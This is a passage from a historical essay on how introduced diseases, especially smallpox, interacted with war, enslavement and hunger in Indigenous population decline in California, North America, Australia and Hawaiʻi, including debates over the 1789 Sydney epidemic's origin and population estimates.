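California offers a larger test. Explorers sailed along its coast from 1542, but Spain founded no permanent settlements there until 1769, so an early pandemic could have spread unobserved during the more than two centuries in between. Terry Jones, Schwitalla and colleagues (2021), in *Historic and bioarchaeological evidence supports late onset of post-Columbian epidemics*, looked for signs of one in people's ages at death. They combined data from 10,256 skeletons, the oldest from about 3050 BC, with 23,459 burial records from the Spanish missions. The Daily Nexus, a student newspaper in Santa Barbara, describes the combined data as the largest set of mortality records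 yet assembled in North America.

Archaeologists can look for signs of epidemics in the ages at which people died. Ordinary mortality falls mainly on small children and the old, so a normal cemetery contains comparatively few people who died at twenty. An epidemic in an unexposed population kills at every age, so its victims look more like a cross-section of the living. The team found a shift towards this pattern only from about 1770, when the missions began. The data could still hide one outbreak in the 1540s, since archaeologists can seldom date a skeleton to within a few years, but the long series of epidemics that Dobyns's totals require would be much harder to miss.

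California's Indigenous population as a whole declined rather slowly. Sherburne Cook estimated that it fell from about 304,000 in 1769 to 150,000 in 1845, an average loss of 0.9% a year. That average greatly understates how deadly the missions were, because many of the 304,000 lived beyond their reach.

*Spatiotemporal distribution of the North American Indigenous population prior to European contact* (Kelly, Mackie and colleagues, 2025) tracks population before Europeans arrived by counting the radiocarbon dates from each period. The count is a rough guide, because more people leave more charcoal, bone and other datable rubbish. The study uses some 100,000 dates from across the United States (Dispatches from Turtle Island, *New World Y1K Demographic Trends*, 2025). The population peaked in about 1150, then declined, and recovered briefly just before 1500. Science (2025) puts the fall from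 the peak at 30% or more. Drought probably contributed to the decline, along with war and disease, and people had abandoned Cahokia, the great town near modern St Louis, by 1350 (Archaeology, *How Many People Lived in North America Before the Arrival of Europeans?*).

The method cannot give absolute numbers, and its results depend on which remains have survived and which ones archaeologists chose to date. In *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest*, Robinson, Bocinsky and colleagues (2020) checked one region's radiocarbon record against independent, much more precise tree-ring dates and found the same decline. But events in different regions did not coincide, and Dispatches from Turtle Island objects to treating events 350 years apart as a single trend.

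The radiocarbon results are a reason not to assume that European germs emptied every abandoned town, but they do not make the later collapse look natural. The earlier decline was 30% over 350 years, an average of about 0.1% a year, which is roughly a thirtieth of the rate at Jemez. The population also seems to have been growing again when the Europeans came. The article in *Science* adds that nobody should use the earlier decline to justify what colonists did.

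Some genetic evidence fits Dobyns better. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, a review article, describes a study of 200 ancient and modern mitochondrial genomes, which mothers pass to their children. The DNA implies that the number of breeding women fell by about half around 500 years ago. The samples covered all the major North American lineages, so the losses were probably widespread. But genetic dates are too imprecise to distinguish the 1520s from the 1620s, and another study in the same review dates a contraction in North America to only about 175 years ago. Neither study can show what caused the decline it found.

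Archaeologists have yet to identify a mass burial from colonial-era smallpox, so graves do little to show how many people died of disease. Alex Garcia-Putnam and colleagues reported this in the *Journal of Anthropological Archaeology* in 2026, after comparing written accounts with excavations on the Great Plains, in the Pacific Northwest, and in Mexico, Panama and Peru. There may have been too few people to dig mass graves. Smithsonian magazine also suggests that archaeologists may not have found them yet, or that missionaries changed how people dealt with the dead by imposing Christian burial customs. Smallpox often leaves no mark on bone, so victims buried in ordinary graves often can't be identified from their skeletons.

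Khrystyne Tschinkel, a bioarchaeologist who reviewed the Chilean smallpox study, told CIDRAP that it was "very odd" to have so many deaths and so little trace of them outside colonial accounts. It is odd, but it does little to help critics of the disease theory, because people who die of hunger or overwork leave bodies too. If anything, the missing graves are evidence against the largest population estimates, whatever the cause of death.

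### Epidemics beyond colonial rule

The evidence from New Mexico and California weighs heavily against a continental pandemic in the sixteenth century, but elsewhere epidemics did reach people whom no colonist governed. One struck the Kaqchikel Maya in 1519. On the coast of New England, Captain John Smith found a large and healthy population in 1614. In 1619, a year before the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth, another English captain, Thomas Dermer, sailed along the same coast and saw old settlements, "not long since populous now utterly void". Daniel Gookin, who later interviewed survivors among the Massachusett people, estimated that 90% had died.

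Jones quotes these accounts and cautions that the inhabitants of an empty village may have moved for the season or fled. That might explain some of what Dermer saw, but not what the survivors told Gookin. Jones also wonders whether the epidemic was so deadly because it struck in winter, when food was short. If so, hunger contributed to the deaths, but the hunger was seasonal and not caused by colonists.

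The north-west coast of North America is a similar case. When George Vancouver's British expedition explored it in 1792, a crew member noted many deserted villages, some big enough for hundreds of people, but could not tell why they were empty. History Today's *The Great Smallpox Epidemic* links these villages to the smallpox that spread across the continent between 1775 and 1782. Europeans had not fought a war of conquest or set up a labour system there.

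Kelton has a better answer to the disease theory for the Southeast. In *Epidemics and Enslavement* (2007), he argued that smallpox became a regional disaster there because of the English trade in Native slaves. English merchants supplied guns and cloth to Native raiders in exchange for captives. Raiders, traders and prisoners moved constantly between the coast and the interior, and could carry the virus through borderlands that few people had crossed before. Communities that feared raids crowded together for defence, which made infection easier, and they could not safely hunt or farm. English trade could therefore cause an epidemic in a town far from any English settlement.

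According to Kracht's 2015 review of Kelton's later book, *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs*, there is no record of an epidemic among the Cherokee of the southern Appalachians before the great smallpox outbreak of 1696–1700. That outbreak began more than 170 years after the virus reached Mexico. Some Cherokees over forty survived the next one, in 1738–39, perhaps because they had caught smallpox in the earlier outbreak.

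The Cherokee also tried to protect themselves from smallpox. They kept away from Charles Town, the South Carolina port from which infection often came, and held a seven-day smallpox ceremony during which the participants shut themselves off from outsiders. Whatever its spiritual meaning, a week of isolation would have reduced the chance of infection. European doctors of the time were still trying to balance the four humours and had little better to offer.

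War undid these precautions. In the Anglo-Cherokee War of 1759–61, colonial troops burned Cherokee villages, and militias brought smallpox, which spread through crowded refugee settlements where people were already starving. During the American Revolution the Cherokee mostly escaped the continental epidemic, but American attacks kept them from recovering from their earlier losses.

In Kracht's summary, human violence was deadlier to the Cherokee than smallpox, and he points out that their population grew between 1721 and 1824. That growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison leaves out their first recorded epidemic, which came before 1721 and may have been the worst. The population could also have fallen sharply and recovered between those dates, since there were at least two severe outbreaks in that period. According to Kracht, Kelton does not want to abandon the idea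 of virgin-soil epidemics altogether, and the refugees of 1760, who needed to escape both the soldiers and the virus, are a good reason not to.

### Why the causes do not add up to 100%

Disease and the other causes of death, such as war, enslavement and hunger, made each other worse, so no single percentage of the deaths can be attributed to disease.

A hypothetical village has 1,000 people, and ordinary deaths are ignored. If soldiers burn the crops but no disease comes, 50 people starve. If smallpox comes while everyone is well fed, all 1,000 catch it and 200 of them, or 20%, die. If soldiers burn the crops and smallpox comes later, 50 people starve before it arrives. The remaining 950 all catch it, and hunger doubles the case fatality rate to 40%, so another 380 die.

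| What happens | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hunger only | 50 |
| Smallpox only | 200 |
| Hunger followed by smallpox | 430 |

Without smallpox, the village would have had 50 deaths instead of 430, so smallpox accounts for 380 of them, or 88%. If the crops had not been burned, it would have had 200 deaths, so hunger accounts for 230, or 53%. The shares add up to 141% because the 180 deaths that required both causes count toward each.

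A historian could split those 180 deaths evenly, which would attribute 67% of all the deaths to smallpox and 33% to hunger. But the even split is a convention, and nothing in the village's history makes it more correct than any other split. A priest who kept a burial register would probably have written "smallpox" beside all 380 names and concluded that hunger had killed only 50 people.

In the imaginary village, most of the people who died would have lived if smallpox had never crossed the Atlantic, and more than half would have lived if the soldiers had left the crops alone. Much of the argument between the two camps is likewise between claims that can both be true. People who want to know what germs contributed to European expansion tend to ask how many would have lived without the disease, while people who want to know what colonisers were responsible for tend to ask how many would have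 lived if the colonisers had acted differently.

In real cases there are more than two causes, and they affect more than the case fatality rate. Crowding refugees together raises the share of people who are infected. Sending men to distant mines lowers the number of births, so the population does not recover before the next outbreak. The more the other causes interact with disease, the less meaningful it is to assign disease a separate percentage of the decline.

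### What changed with colonial rule

Historians can't observe the effects of smallpox and Spanish conquest separately, but they can compare places where the same diseases met different conditions. Jones reproduces a list of ratios of the population before contact to the population afterwards, which includes Newson's figures for coastal and highland Peru. The last column converts each ratio into the share of the original population that survived.

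| Region | Population before and after | People left for every 100 at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Peruvian coast | 58 : 1 | 2 |
| Mexico, hardest-hit areas | 47.8 : 1 | 2 |
| Nicaragua | 40 : 1 | 3 |
| Honduras | 24 : 1 | 4 |
| Mexico, least affected areas | 6.6 : 1 | 15 |
| Chiapas | 5.1 : 1 | 20 |
| Peruvian highlands | 3.4 : 1 | 29 |

The remaining population includes descendants of the original inhabitants, and the people who disappeared had not necessarily died. In the decades after the conquest, Spanish slavers shipped large numbers of captives out of Nicaragua and Honduras, mostly to Panama and Peru. The share of the population remaining was about eight times as large in Chiapas, in the south of what is now Mexico, as in Nicaragua, and the slave trade is an obvious possible cause of part of the difference.

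Losses were generally lower in the mountains, where malaria could not spread as easily and remote villages had fewer dealings with Spaniards. These advantages usually came together, so their effects are very hard to separate. Newson concluded that a people's settlement pattern, social organisation and way of getting food all affected its losses.

Comparisons within one region are more convincing. The Maya of Lamanai, whom the Spaniards colonised heavily, died at higher rates than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. The Peruvian district of Huamanga lost only 20% of its people between 1532 and 1570, and one historian attributed this relatively small loss to high birth rates, altitude, shrewd politics and luck. In the American Southwest, the Navajo population, which herded animals and could move, grew steadily after Europeans arrived, while the neighbouring Hopi did worse under American settlement.

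Livi Bacci's comparisons also suggest that disease alone does not explain the decline. The Taíno population collapsed under forced labour, with no recorded major epidemic. In the Jesuit missions of Paraguay, smallpox returned repeatedly, but the Guaraní population recovered between outbreaks. Livi Bacci attributes much of this recovery to early marriage and many births, in communities that had enough food and some protection from slave raiders and colonists' labour demands. The missions of New Mexico and California also gathered people together and exposed them to infection, but their populations did not recover in this way.

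These differences are too large to fit Cook's claim that the type of colonial regime made no difference. But even the least affected region in the table lost most of its people, so there is still a case for a large common cause. All these peoples lacked acquired immunity, and that seems the safest part of the explanation. Colonial rule probably explains much of why some regions lost even more.

### Was anyone to blame?

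The dispute is partly moral. Jones argues that the phrase "no immunity" makes the deaths look inevitable and blameless. If isolation had doomed Indigenous Americans thousands of years earlier, any visitor from Eurasia would have set off the same disaster, and what the visitors did next would hardly matter. Jones quotes the economist Thomas Sowell, who wrote that "the unwitting spread of diseases is morally neutral". The historian David Stannard complained that an emphasis on microbes made the deaths of tens of millions look inadvertent.

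Jones has a good precedent for worrying that biological explanations of epidemics can hide social causes. White doctors in South Africa attributed tuberculosis among African mineworkers to their supposed lack of racial experience with the disease, which drew attention away from the miners' living and working conditions. Jones also compares modern writers with the Puritans, who thought God had sent sickness to clear New England for them. The modern writers cite molecular biology instead of God, but both explanations relieve observers of responsibility.

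The comparison is clever but a little unfair. An explanation can comfort guilty people and still be correct, and the historians Jones criticises mostly condemn how Europeans treated Indigenous Americans. Indigenous Americans' lack of immunity also doesn't make the colonisers innocent. The colonial troops who burned Cherokee towns may not have intended to spread smallpox, but they did intend to leave people without food or shelter, and they were responsible for the consequences. The virus's first arrival is different, because nobody in 1520 could have prevented smallpox from crossing the Atlantic except by giving up the voyages.

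Jones argues that the outcome was not inevitable. If Chinese ships had brought Eurasian diseases in the 1420s, Jones suggests, American populations would have had decades to recover before Columbus. Jones also suggests that Tenochtitlan might have coped better if smallpox had struck after Cortés's retreat instead of during the siege. But McCaa's chronology places the epidemic between the retreat and the siege, and the city fell anyway. The general point is still reasonable, because the same virus could kill far more people in a hungry winter or a refugee camp than in a well-supplied village.

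The two sides are closer on the facts than in their rhetoric. Both accept that Europeans and Africans brought diseases that were new to the Americas, that the epidemics were terrible, and that hunger and war made them worse. Few specialists now argue that a single pandemic emptied the continent in the 1520s, and hardly anyone denies that smallpox sometimes arrived before the colonists. The two sides differ mainly over how often smallpox arrived first and how many of the sick would have recovered in peacetime.

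For conquest, the order of events matters more than the final share of deaths caused by disease. In New England the great epidemic came first, and the Pilgrims built Plymouth on the site of a village it had emptied. In New Mexico the Spaniards were already in charge when the population collapsed, and the losses may have weakened their position. According to the SlugBooks summary, the Pueblo peoples' growing awareness of how many they had lost was probably the main reason they united against the Spaniards, more important than religious persecution. In 1680 they drove the Spaniards out and kept them out for twelve years.

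## What did smallpox do in Aboriginal Australia in 1789 and 1829–31?

The First Fleet, eleven British ships under Captain Arthur Phillip, landed convicts and marines at Sydney Harbour in January 1788. Fifteen months later, while the colony was still short of food and confined to a few clearings, smallpox broke out among the Aboriginal people around it. A second epidemic followed forty years later, much of it in areas that colonists had not settled. Historians still dispute where the first epidemic came from, and a few doubt that it was smallpox.

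### The outbreak near Sydney

Early in April 1789, colonists working down the harbour began to find the bodies of Aboriginal people every day, on the beaches and in hollows in the rocks. They learned the cause was smallpox when they brought a sick family into the settlement. *A Brief History of Smallpox and Vaccination in New South Wales* (Mullins, 1898) reprints the account of David Collins, the colony's judge advocate. Collins understood that many families had died and that others had fled inland, which probably spread the disease.

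His informant was Arabanoo, an Aboriginal man whom officers had seized the previous December, on Phillip's orders, to serve as a go-between. When the colonists took Arabanoo down the harbour to look for his friends, he found nobody alive and cried "All dead! All dead!" Watkin Tench, a marine officer, describes in *A Complete Account of the Settlement* how Arabanoo comforted the patients and buried one of them. He then fell ill and died on 18 May. Of the five Aboriginal people the colonists had taken in, only a boy, Nanbaree, and a girl of fourteen, Booron, survived. In June an exploring party found people sick with smallpox well inland, on the Hawkesbury River.

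Phillip reported in 1790 that about half the people of the district had died. Nobody had made a count, and this famous figure comes from the impression of Bennelong, another captive, who had survived the disease.

A death toll of half is high but possible. *What is the case fatality rate of smallpox?* puts the rate at 43–55% in Iceland's similar epidemic of 1707–09. At 55%, smallpox would have to infect 91% of a district to kill half of it, and at 43% it could not kill half even if it infected everyone. But lack of care probably raised the rate around Sydney. The colonial writer William Wentworth reported that people abandoned their relatives at the first sign of the disease, and that many may have died from lack of food. Wentworth dated this outbreak to before 1788, though Mullins thinks he meant the 1789 outbreak.

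No white colonist caught the disease. Campbell explains in *Invisible Invaders* (2002) that most had survived smallpox in childhood or undergone variolation, in which a doctor scratched material from a smallpox patient into the skin to cause a milder infection. That does not explain why the colony's small children escaped too. They may have been lucky that the surgeons kept the patients in a separate hut. One outsider did die, a Native American sailor from the ship *Supply*, who presumably had neither protection.

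### The second epidemic

Colonists saw only the edges of the second epidemic. In February 1829 the explorer Charles Sturt reached the Darling River, far beyond the last cattle stations, and found a violent skin disease killing many people there. Campbell traces outbreaks across eastern Australia from 1824 to 1832. By 1831 the disease was around Bathurst, on the western edge of settlement, and the governor sent an army surgeon, John Mair, who investigated and reported that it was smallpox. Colonial surgeons vaccinated Aboriginal people in some districts, which had not been possible in 1789, and some of the sick in the settled areas received food.

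Smallpox also struck the peoples of what is now Victoria, where permanent British settlement did not begin until 1834. Anyone there who had survived the first epidemic was about forty or older by the second, so nearly everyone else could catch the disease.

Later explorers saw pockmarked faces across the south-east, but the scars could date from either epidemic, so it is hard to tell how far the first one spread. Nitschke, Williams and colleagues (2025) found in *A spatio-stochastic SEIR model of the 1789 smallpox epidemic in Dharawal Country* that many written reports were vague references to disease or oral histories of outbreaks many years earlier.

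### Where did the virus come from?

The 1789 epidemic began too late to have come from the French, whom most early colonists blamed. The explorer Lapérouse had anchored two ships in Botany Bay, just south of Sydney, for six weeks in early 1788, and an infection from them would have broken out that year, as Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* (2025) points out. The supply ship *Sirius* cannot have brought the virus from Cape Town either, because it returned on 2 May, when the epidemic was already weeks old.

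The smallpox may also have come from the colony's own medical stores. Tench wrote in a footnote that the surgeons had brought "variolous matter in bottles", meaning material for variolation. In the same sentence he dismissed the idea that it had caused the epidemic as too wild to consider, but he gave no reason. The Spectator Australia (2026) objects that the accusation against the British rests mainly on this one witness, but he is a good witness on this point because he had no motive to invent the bottles.

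Some historians have argued that the virus could not have survived an eight-month voyage. In Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak* (2026), the archaeologist Alan Williams answers that the surgeons could have collected fresh scabs in Rio de Janeiro or Cape Town. But the fleet left Cape Town in November 1787, so even scabs from there would have been seventeen months old when the epidemic began, and would have been through an Australian summer. The virus can survive that long in dried scabs in good conditions, and Dutch researchers once recovered live virus from scabs after thirteen years at room temperature. Heat and damp destroy it much sooner, though, so survival in Sydney was possible but far from certain.

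If the virus came from the bottles, nobody knows how it got out. *Smallpox and Cowpox under the Southern Cross* argues that matter from Cape Town may have caused the epidemic, and examines how variolation could have spread it. A surgeon who variolated a colonist's child could have started an outbreak without meaning to. But no such child appears in the records, and Kontorovich, in *Disease Posters*, quotes the view that there is no known evidence that anyone used the material in the colony. A bottle could also have been lost or stolen, which would have left no record.

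The economic historian Noel Butlin raised the possibility in 1983 that smallpox was released deliberately, and Craig Mear and Chris Warren have since developed the case. Warren argues that the marines were short of ammunition, felt threatened, and used smallpox as a weapon, as British officers had tried to do at Fort Pitt in North America in 1763. Western Sydney University's *How the kidnapping of a First Nations man on New Year’s Eve* (2022) dates the release to Arabanoo's capture on 31 December 1788. The proposed date is feasible, because smallpox would need about three months to spread from a few patients and cause the number of deaths found in April. But Arabanoo himself stayed well until May.

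No document records a plan to release smallpox deliberately. Smithsonian magazine's *Smallpox Scabs That British Doctors Used to Inoculate Patients* reports that the researchers who built a 2026 computer model of the epidemic doubt Phillip would have ordered a release, because he was trying to build good relations. They also concede that their model cannot provide direct evidence of intent. The colonists took smallpox patients into their own settlement while it contained unprotected infants, which would be odd if they were using the virus as a weapon. One or two marines could still have acted without telling anyone. Many families in Sydney's Dharawal community have long suspected a deliberate release. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the British had the means and a precedent, but there is no direct evidence for it.

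Campbell thinks the outbreaks of 1789 and 1829–31 began in northern Australia. Macassan fishermen from Sulawesi, in what is now Indonesia, regularly sailed there for trepang, or sea cucumber, and sometimes stayed for six months. Smallpox was common in their home islands, and the crossing was short enough for an infected sailor to arrive still infectious. In the 1870s newcomers to the Northern Territory saw pockmarked Aboriginal people who had had contact with the fishermen. Historians largely accept that the outbreaks of the 1860s began in the north.

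This theory doesn't depend on the bottles, and it fits the absence of smallpox on the First Fleet. Collins also noticed that the Aboriginal people around Sydney had a name for the disease, *gal-gal-la*, which suggested to him that they had encountered it before. But they could have coined the name that month or used an old word for a rash.

The main objection to a Macassan source is that Sydney is roughly 3,000 km from the Macassan fishing grounds, and much of the country between them is dry and was thinly populated. If each round of infection carried the virus 50 km, it would have needed 60 rounds and more than two years to reach Sydney. Even if each round had a 95% chance of leading to the next, a single chain of infection would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that far. At 98% per round the chance would be about 30%, and several chains at once would improve the odds, so the likelihood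 depends heavily on how often people met. The timing is also suspicious, because Macassans had been visiting for decades, yet the virus would have had to reach Sydney within fifteen months of the British.

Nitschke's team published the most direct test of this theory in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. An early version of their model divides the land into patches. People move between patches by land and water, partly according to the season, and temporarily avoid infected places. Within each patch, they go from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and then recover or die. Who infects whom depends on chance.

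Smallpox introduced in the north would have been extremely unlikely to reach Sydney, even with generous assumptions about movement, according to James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000 Indigenous Australians*. When the simulated epidemic began in Sydney, it spread along the coast and major rivers such as the Murray and Lachlan. Bradshaw, Russell and colleagues (2026) write in *Sydney’s 1789 smallpox epidemic came from the First Fleet* that the epidemic might have reached Townsville in the north and Adelaide in the west, and persisted for up to 21 years.

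These results seriously weaken the northern theory, but they support a British origin only indirectly. The team compared two starting points, and evidence against one does not show how the virus got out of a bottle at the other. The model also depends on reconstructions of eighteenth-century travel, for which the evidence is patchy.

If the disease was chickenpox, the bottles are not needed to explain the outbreak. The archaeologist Richard Wright suggested chickenpox, and John Carmody and Boyd Hunter later took up the idea. The chickenpox virus stays in the nerves for life and can return decades later as shingles, which can give chickenpox to anyone who has not had it. A healthy colonist could therefore have brought it to Sydney. A 2021 letter in Australian Book Review proposes that colonists with shingles infected the settlement's children, who infected Aboriginal people. Carmody told The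 Canberra Times, in *Chickenpox blamed for Aboriginal deaths*, that the children had probably played together. If the colony's children had already had chickenpox, that would also explain why they stayed well in April 1789.

But chickenpox can hardly explain so many deaths. It kills far fewer than 1% of patients in the populations doctors have studied, adults included, and hunger is unlikely to raise that to anywhere near 50%. Many survivors around Sydney also had typical smallpox scars. The letter suggests that the surgeons would not have been able to tell the two diseases apart, because doctors had first distinguished them only in 1767. Yet Thomas Jamison, who had been a surgeon's mate on the First Fleet, warned in the *Sydney Gazette* in 1804 that inexperienced people mistook chickenpox for smallpox, so at least one of the fleet's medical men had learned the difference by then.

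An accidental escape of smallpox from the surgeons' stores now looks the most likely origin, mostly because the other explanations have larger gaps in their evidence. It also requires fewer unproven steps than a deliberate release.

### Butlin's back-calculation

The cause of the epidemic also affects estimates of how many people lived in Australia before the British came. Live Science traces the long-accepted figure of about 300,000 to a study from the 1930s, which relied on the numbers left after a century of disease and violence. Butlin thought that such figures missed everyone who had died before a settler could count them. He worked backwards from later populations, restoring the losses from each cause. In its simplest form the calculation is

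P₁₇₈₈ = P_later / (s₁ × s₂ × s₃)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the population that survived each smallpox epidemic, and s₃ is the share left after all other causes of decline. Suppose a region had 10,000 Aboriginal people in 1850 and the other causes had left a quarter of the population.

| Share killed by each epidemic | Implied population in 1788 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 71,000 |
| 50% | 160,000 |
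| 60% | 250,000 |

Butlin's scenarios pointed to about 250,000 people in what are now New South Wales and Victoria alone, roughly five times the accepted figure for that area. They assume smallpox was about as deadly in country no colonist had seen as in places with records, and that the population recovered little between the epidemics. In the example above, growth of only 0.5% a year for forty years would reduce the middle answer from 160,000 to 131,000.

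Butlin's totals are partly circular because they assume high death rates, as Dobyns's do for the Americas. Hunter and Carmody (2015), in *Estimating the Aboriginal Population in Early Colonial Australia*, re-examined his scenarios with chickenpox as a possible cause of the deaths. If the disease was milder, fewer deaths would be added back, and the estimate of the 1788 population would be smaller. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, have since adapted Butlin's technique to Tasmania, where previous estimates ranged from 800 to 20,000.

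The archaeologists Peter White and John Mulvaney estimated the continent's population at 750,000. Many of the researchers who worked on the 2026 smallpox model now favour two to three million. The model also uses high population estimates like these to calculate its death toll of 40,000 to 220,000. Live Science gives only the upper figure. The toll assumes that 60% of infected people died. At a fatality rate of 49%, the middle of the Icelandic range, the same number of infections would cause about 33,000 to 180,000 deaths.

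### What the epidemics changed

Nobody was close to defeating the colony when the first epidemic broke out, so the epidemic did not save it from military defeat. About a thousand colonists had settled among perhaps 1,500 Aboriginal people, by Phillip's rough estimate for the district. Aboriginal people mainly attacked colonists who strayed into the bush. Hunger was a greater danger, and Tench described general joy when the *Sirius* arrived with flour and salted food in May 1789.

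The disease did not end resistance around Sydney either. Tench wrote that attacks on stragglers continued, and Arabanoo's death from smallpox ruined Phillip's plan to use him as a go-between. Shane Ingrey, a Dharawal researcher who worked on the 2026 model, told James Cook University that the colonists' records show Aboriginal people living and fishing in the harbour again within about a month.

The epidemic probably made expansion easier. The sick people whom Phillip's party met on the Hawkesbury welcomed the boats. Smallpox had already reduced the population when settlers began to farm along the river a few years later, though the survivors and their children fought the settlers on and off for two decades.

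Farther inland, smallpox often arrived before settlers brought their sheep. In the foreword to Campbell's book, the virologist Frank Fenner argues that losses from introduced diseases weakened resistance to the seizure of land. His argument is most convincing for Victoria and the Murray valley, where stockowners arrived within a few years of the second epidemic. It is less convincing around Bathurst, where the Wiradjuri people fought the settlers in 1824 and the government suppressed them under martial law several years before Mair came to investigate smallpox. In Tasmania, which neither epidemic is known to have reached, the British took control in about thirty years.

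Settlers also killed Aboriginal people and drove survivors off the land that fed them. Flour, sugar and fatty meat replaced scarce bush foods, and alcohol and sexual exploitation disrupted families, according to a 2005 article in Australian Book Review. Campbell adds that tuberculosis followed smallpox in newly settled districts.

The researchers who favour the high population estimate think that disease, its social effects and frontier violence caused about 2.4 million additional deaths across Australia. Even 220,000 deaths in the first smallpox epidemic would be only 9% of that total, though the share would be higher in the south-east. The south-eastern peoples might have recovered much of the population they lost to smallpox if they had had forty or fifty years of peace, but by the 1840s settlers' sheep and cattle occupied much of their best land.

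## Did introduced disease cost Pacific island societies their independence?

In the Pacific islands, decades often separated the worst epidemics from the loss of independence, and either could come first. In parts of south-eastern Australia, by contrast, smallpox and settlers arrived within a few years of each other.

| Place | Loss of independence | Main losses from disease |
|---|---|---|
| Aotearoa New Zealand | Treaty with Britain in 1840, then wars until 1872 | Decline until the 1890s |
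| Marquesas | France annexes the islands in 1842 | Long decline, with smallpox in 1863 |
| Fiji | Chiefs cede the islands to Britain in October 1874 | Epidemics around 1800, measles in 1875 |
| Rapa Nui (Easter Island) | Chile annexes the island in 1888 | Smallpox in 1863 |
| Hawaiʻi | American-led coup in 1893 | Decline from 1778, epidemic in 1804 |
| Samoa | Germany and the United States divide the islands in 1899 | Influenza in 1918 |

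The most famous epidemics in Fiji and Samoa came after foreigners had taken control, so they cannot explain the takeovers. But Hawaiians lived through more than a century of population decline under their own rulers. If disease led to their loss of independence, it did so slowly, by changing who owned and worked the land.

### How many Hawaiians were there in 1778?

Hawaiʻi's first census, in 1831, counted about 130,000 people. *A New Estimate of the Hawaiian Population for 1778* (Swanson 2019) lists earlier estimates of 200,000 to 1 million people for 1778, the year Captain James Cook arrived. The historian David Stannard proposed the highest, 800,000 to 1 million, in 1989. The last two columns show how far and how fast the population must have fallen to reach 130,000 in 1831.

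| Estimate for 1778 | Population | Fall by 1831 | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Dixon, fur trader, 1787 | 200,000 | 35% | 0.8% |
| William Bligh, with Cook | 242,200 | 46% | 1.2% |
| James King, with Cook | 400,000 | 68% | 2.1% |
| Swanson | 683,200 | 81% | 3.1% |
| Stannard, lowest figure | 800,000 | 84% | 3.4% |

King counted houses at Kealakekua Bay and calculated that about 800 people lived there per mile of coast. He then assumed that three-quarters of the islands' coastline was as densely populated and the rest was empty. Stannard doubled King's total, arguing that King had missed some houses, ignored inland settlements and based his count on a dry, thinly populated district.

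Bushnell (1993) answers in *“The Horror” Reconsidered* that Kealakekua was one of the busiest places in the islands. Thousands of people had gathered there to meet Cook, and many of the houses King counted may have been temporary, since Hawaiians could put up thatched huts in a couple of hours. Custom also required each family to have at least three houses, one for sleeping and separate ones for men and women to eat in.

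Stannard also relied on Dobyns's ratio of 20 people before contact for every survivor, which gives a precontact population of 800,000 from 40,000 survivors. But five of the six epidemic diseases on which Dobyns based his theory were unlikely to reach Hawaiʻi early, because infections such as smallpox and measles usually died out on board during the long voyage. Smallpox did not arrive until 1853, after the gold rush had turned San Francisco, only a few weeks' sail away, into a city.

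Swanson made the estimate by running a population forecast backwards. The number of Native Hawaiians aged 10–14 in 1920 was 86% of the number aged 0–4 in 1910, so dividing the 1920 number by 0.86 gives the 1910 number. Swanson calculated such ratios for every age group and applied them decade by decade back to 1770. The results are close to the official counts from 1850 to 1900.

The method assumes that Hawaiians survived at the same rates in the 1780s as in the 1910s. A small error in the yearly rate becomes a very large one over 140 years, and the estimates before 1850 are unreliable. Swanson's series implies about 145,000 people in 1831, roughly a tenth more than the census count. It also shows the population falling by a fifth between 1770 and 1778, before any of Cook's sailors had landed.

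Bushnell read accounts by visitors from dozens of ships that called between 1778 and 1803. None described a major epidemic, although many mentioned venereal disease. In 1792 the British captain George Vancouver thought that the village of Waimea, on Kauaʻi, had shrunk by at least two-thirds since Cook's visit. The chiefs blamed war, and many of the men were away fighting. Two years later he saw thousands of people at a dance there. Hawaiians were also digging new irrigation systems on Oʻahu in the early 1800s, which would be unlikely if half the island's people had just died.

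Bushnell thinks the once-standard figure of 250,000 is too low and King's may be too high. A population between 300,000 and 450,000 seems most likely, which would mean it fell by 87–91% by 1890, when about 40,000 Hawaiians remained.

The size of the first great epidemic, in 1804, is just as uncertain. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs' *Estimated Population of the Hawaiian Islands* shows the population falling from 266,000 in 1803 to 154,000 in 1804, a loss of 42%. In *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016) report estimates of only 5,000 to 15,000 deaths. They suspect dysentery, while Bushnell favours typhoid. Hawaiian historians remembered the epidemic as a catastrophe, but a 42% loss would need much better evidence than anyone has produced.

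### The children who were never born

Cook's crews brought venereal disease to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in January 1778. Cook had forbidden his men to sleep with Hawaiian women, but they disobeyed. When the ships returned that November, people off Maui already had symptoms and blamed the sailors. According to Stannard's *Disease and Infertility* (1990), the infections had spread across the whole island chain within ten months.

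Gonorrhoea can scar a woman's fallopian tubes and leave her unable to conceive, and syphilis can cause miscarriages and stillbirths. Both can therefore shrink a population without killing many adults. Suppose an island has 1,000 people, with 40 births and 40 deaths a year. If venereal disease halves the birth rate and the death rate stays the same, the population shrinks by 2% a year, leaving 364 people after fifty years. An epidemic that killed 30% of the original 1,000 in a single season but did not affect later births would leave 700.

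From 1831 to 1890 the number of Hawaiians fell by an average of 2% a year. According to Cultural Survival's *The Hawaiians*, the measles, whooping cough and smallpox epidemics of these decades each killed up to 10% of the population. One such epidemic every ten years would explain only about half of the decline. Low birth rates could explain much of the rest, along with tuberculosis and high infant mortality. Bushnell rejects Stannard's population figures but agrees about infertility, and thinks venereal disease probably reduced the population more than any other illness in the long run.

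### Land, labour and the end of the Hawaiian kingdom

The kingdom itself formed during these years. King Kamehameha had conquered most of the islands by 1795 and was on Oʻahu in 1804, preparing to invade Kauaʻi, when the epidemic struck his army. Here disease hindered a conquest. The invasion never took place, and Kauaʻi's ruler submitted by agreement in 1810.

The monarchy also survived the loss of a king. Kamehameha II and his queen, Kamāmalu, visited London in 1824 and died of measles there. Shanks suggests in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases* that they caught it at a home for soldiers' children. The king's younger brother succeeded him and reigned for almost thirty years.

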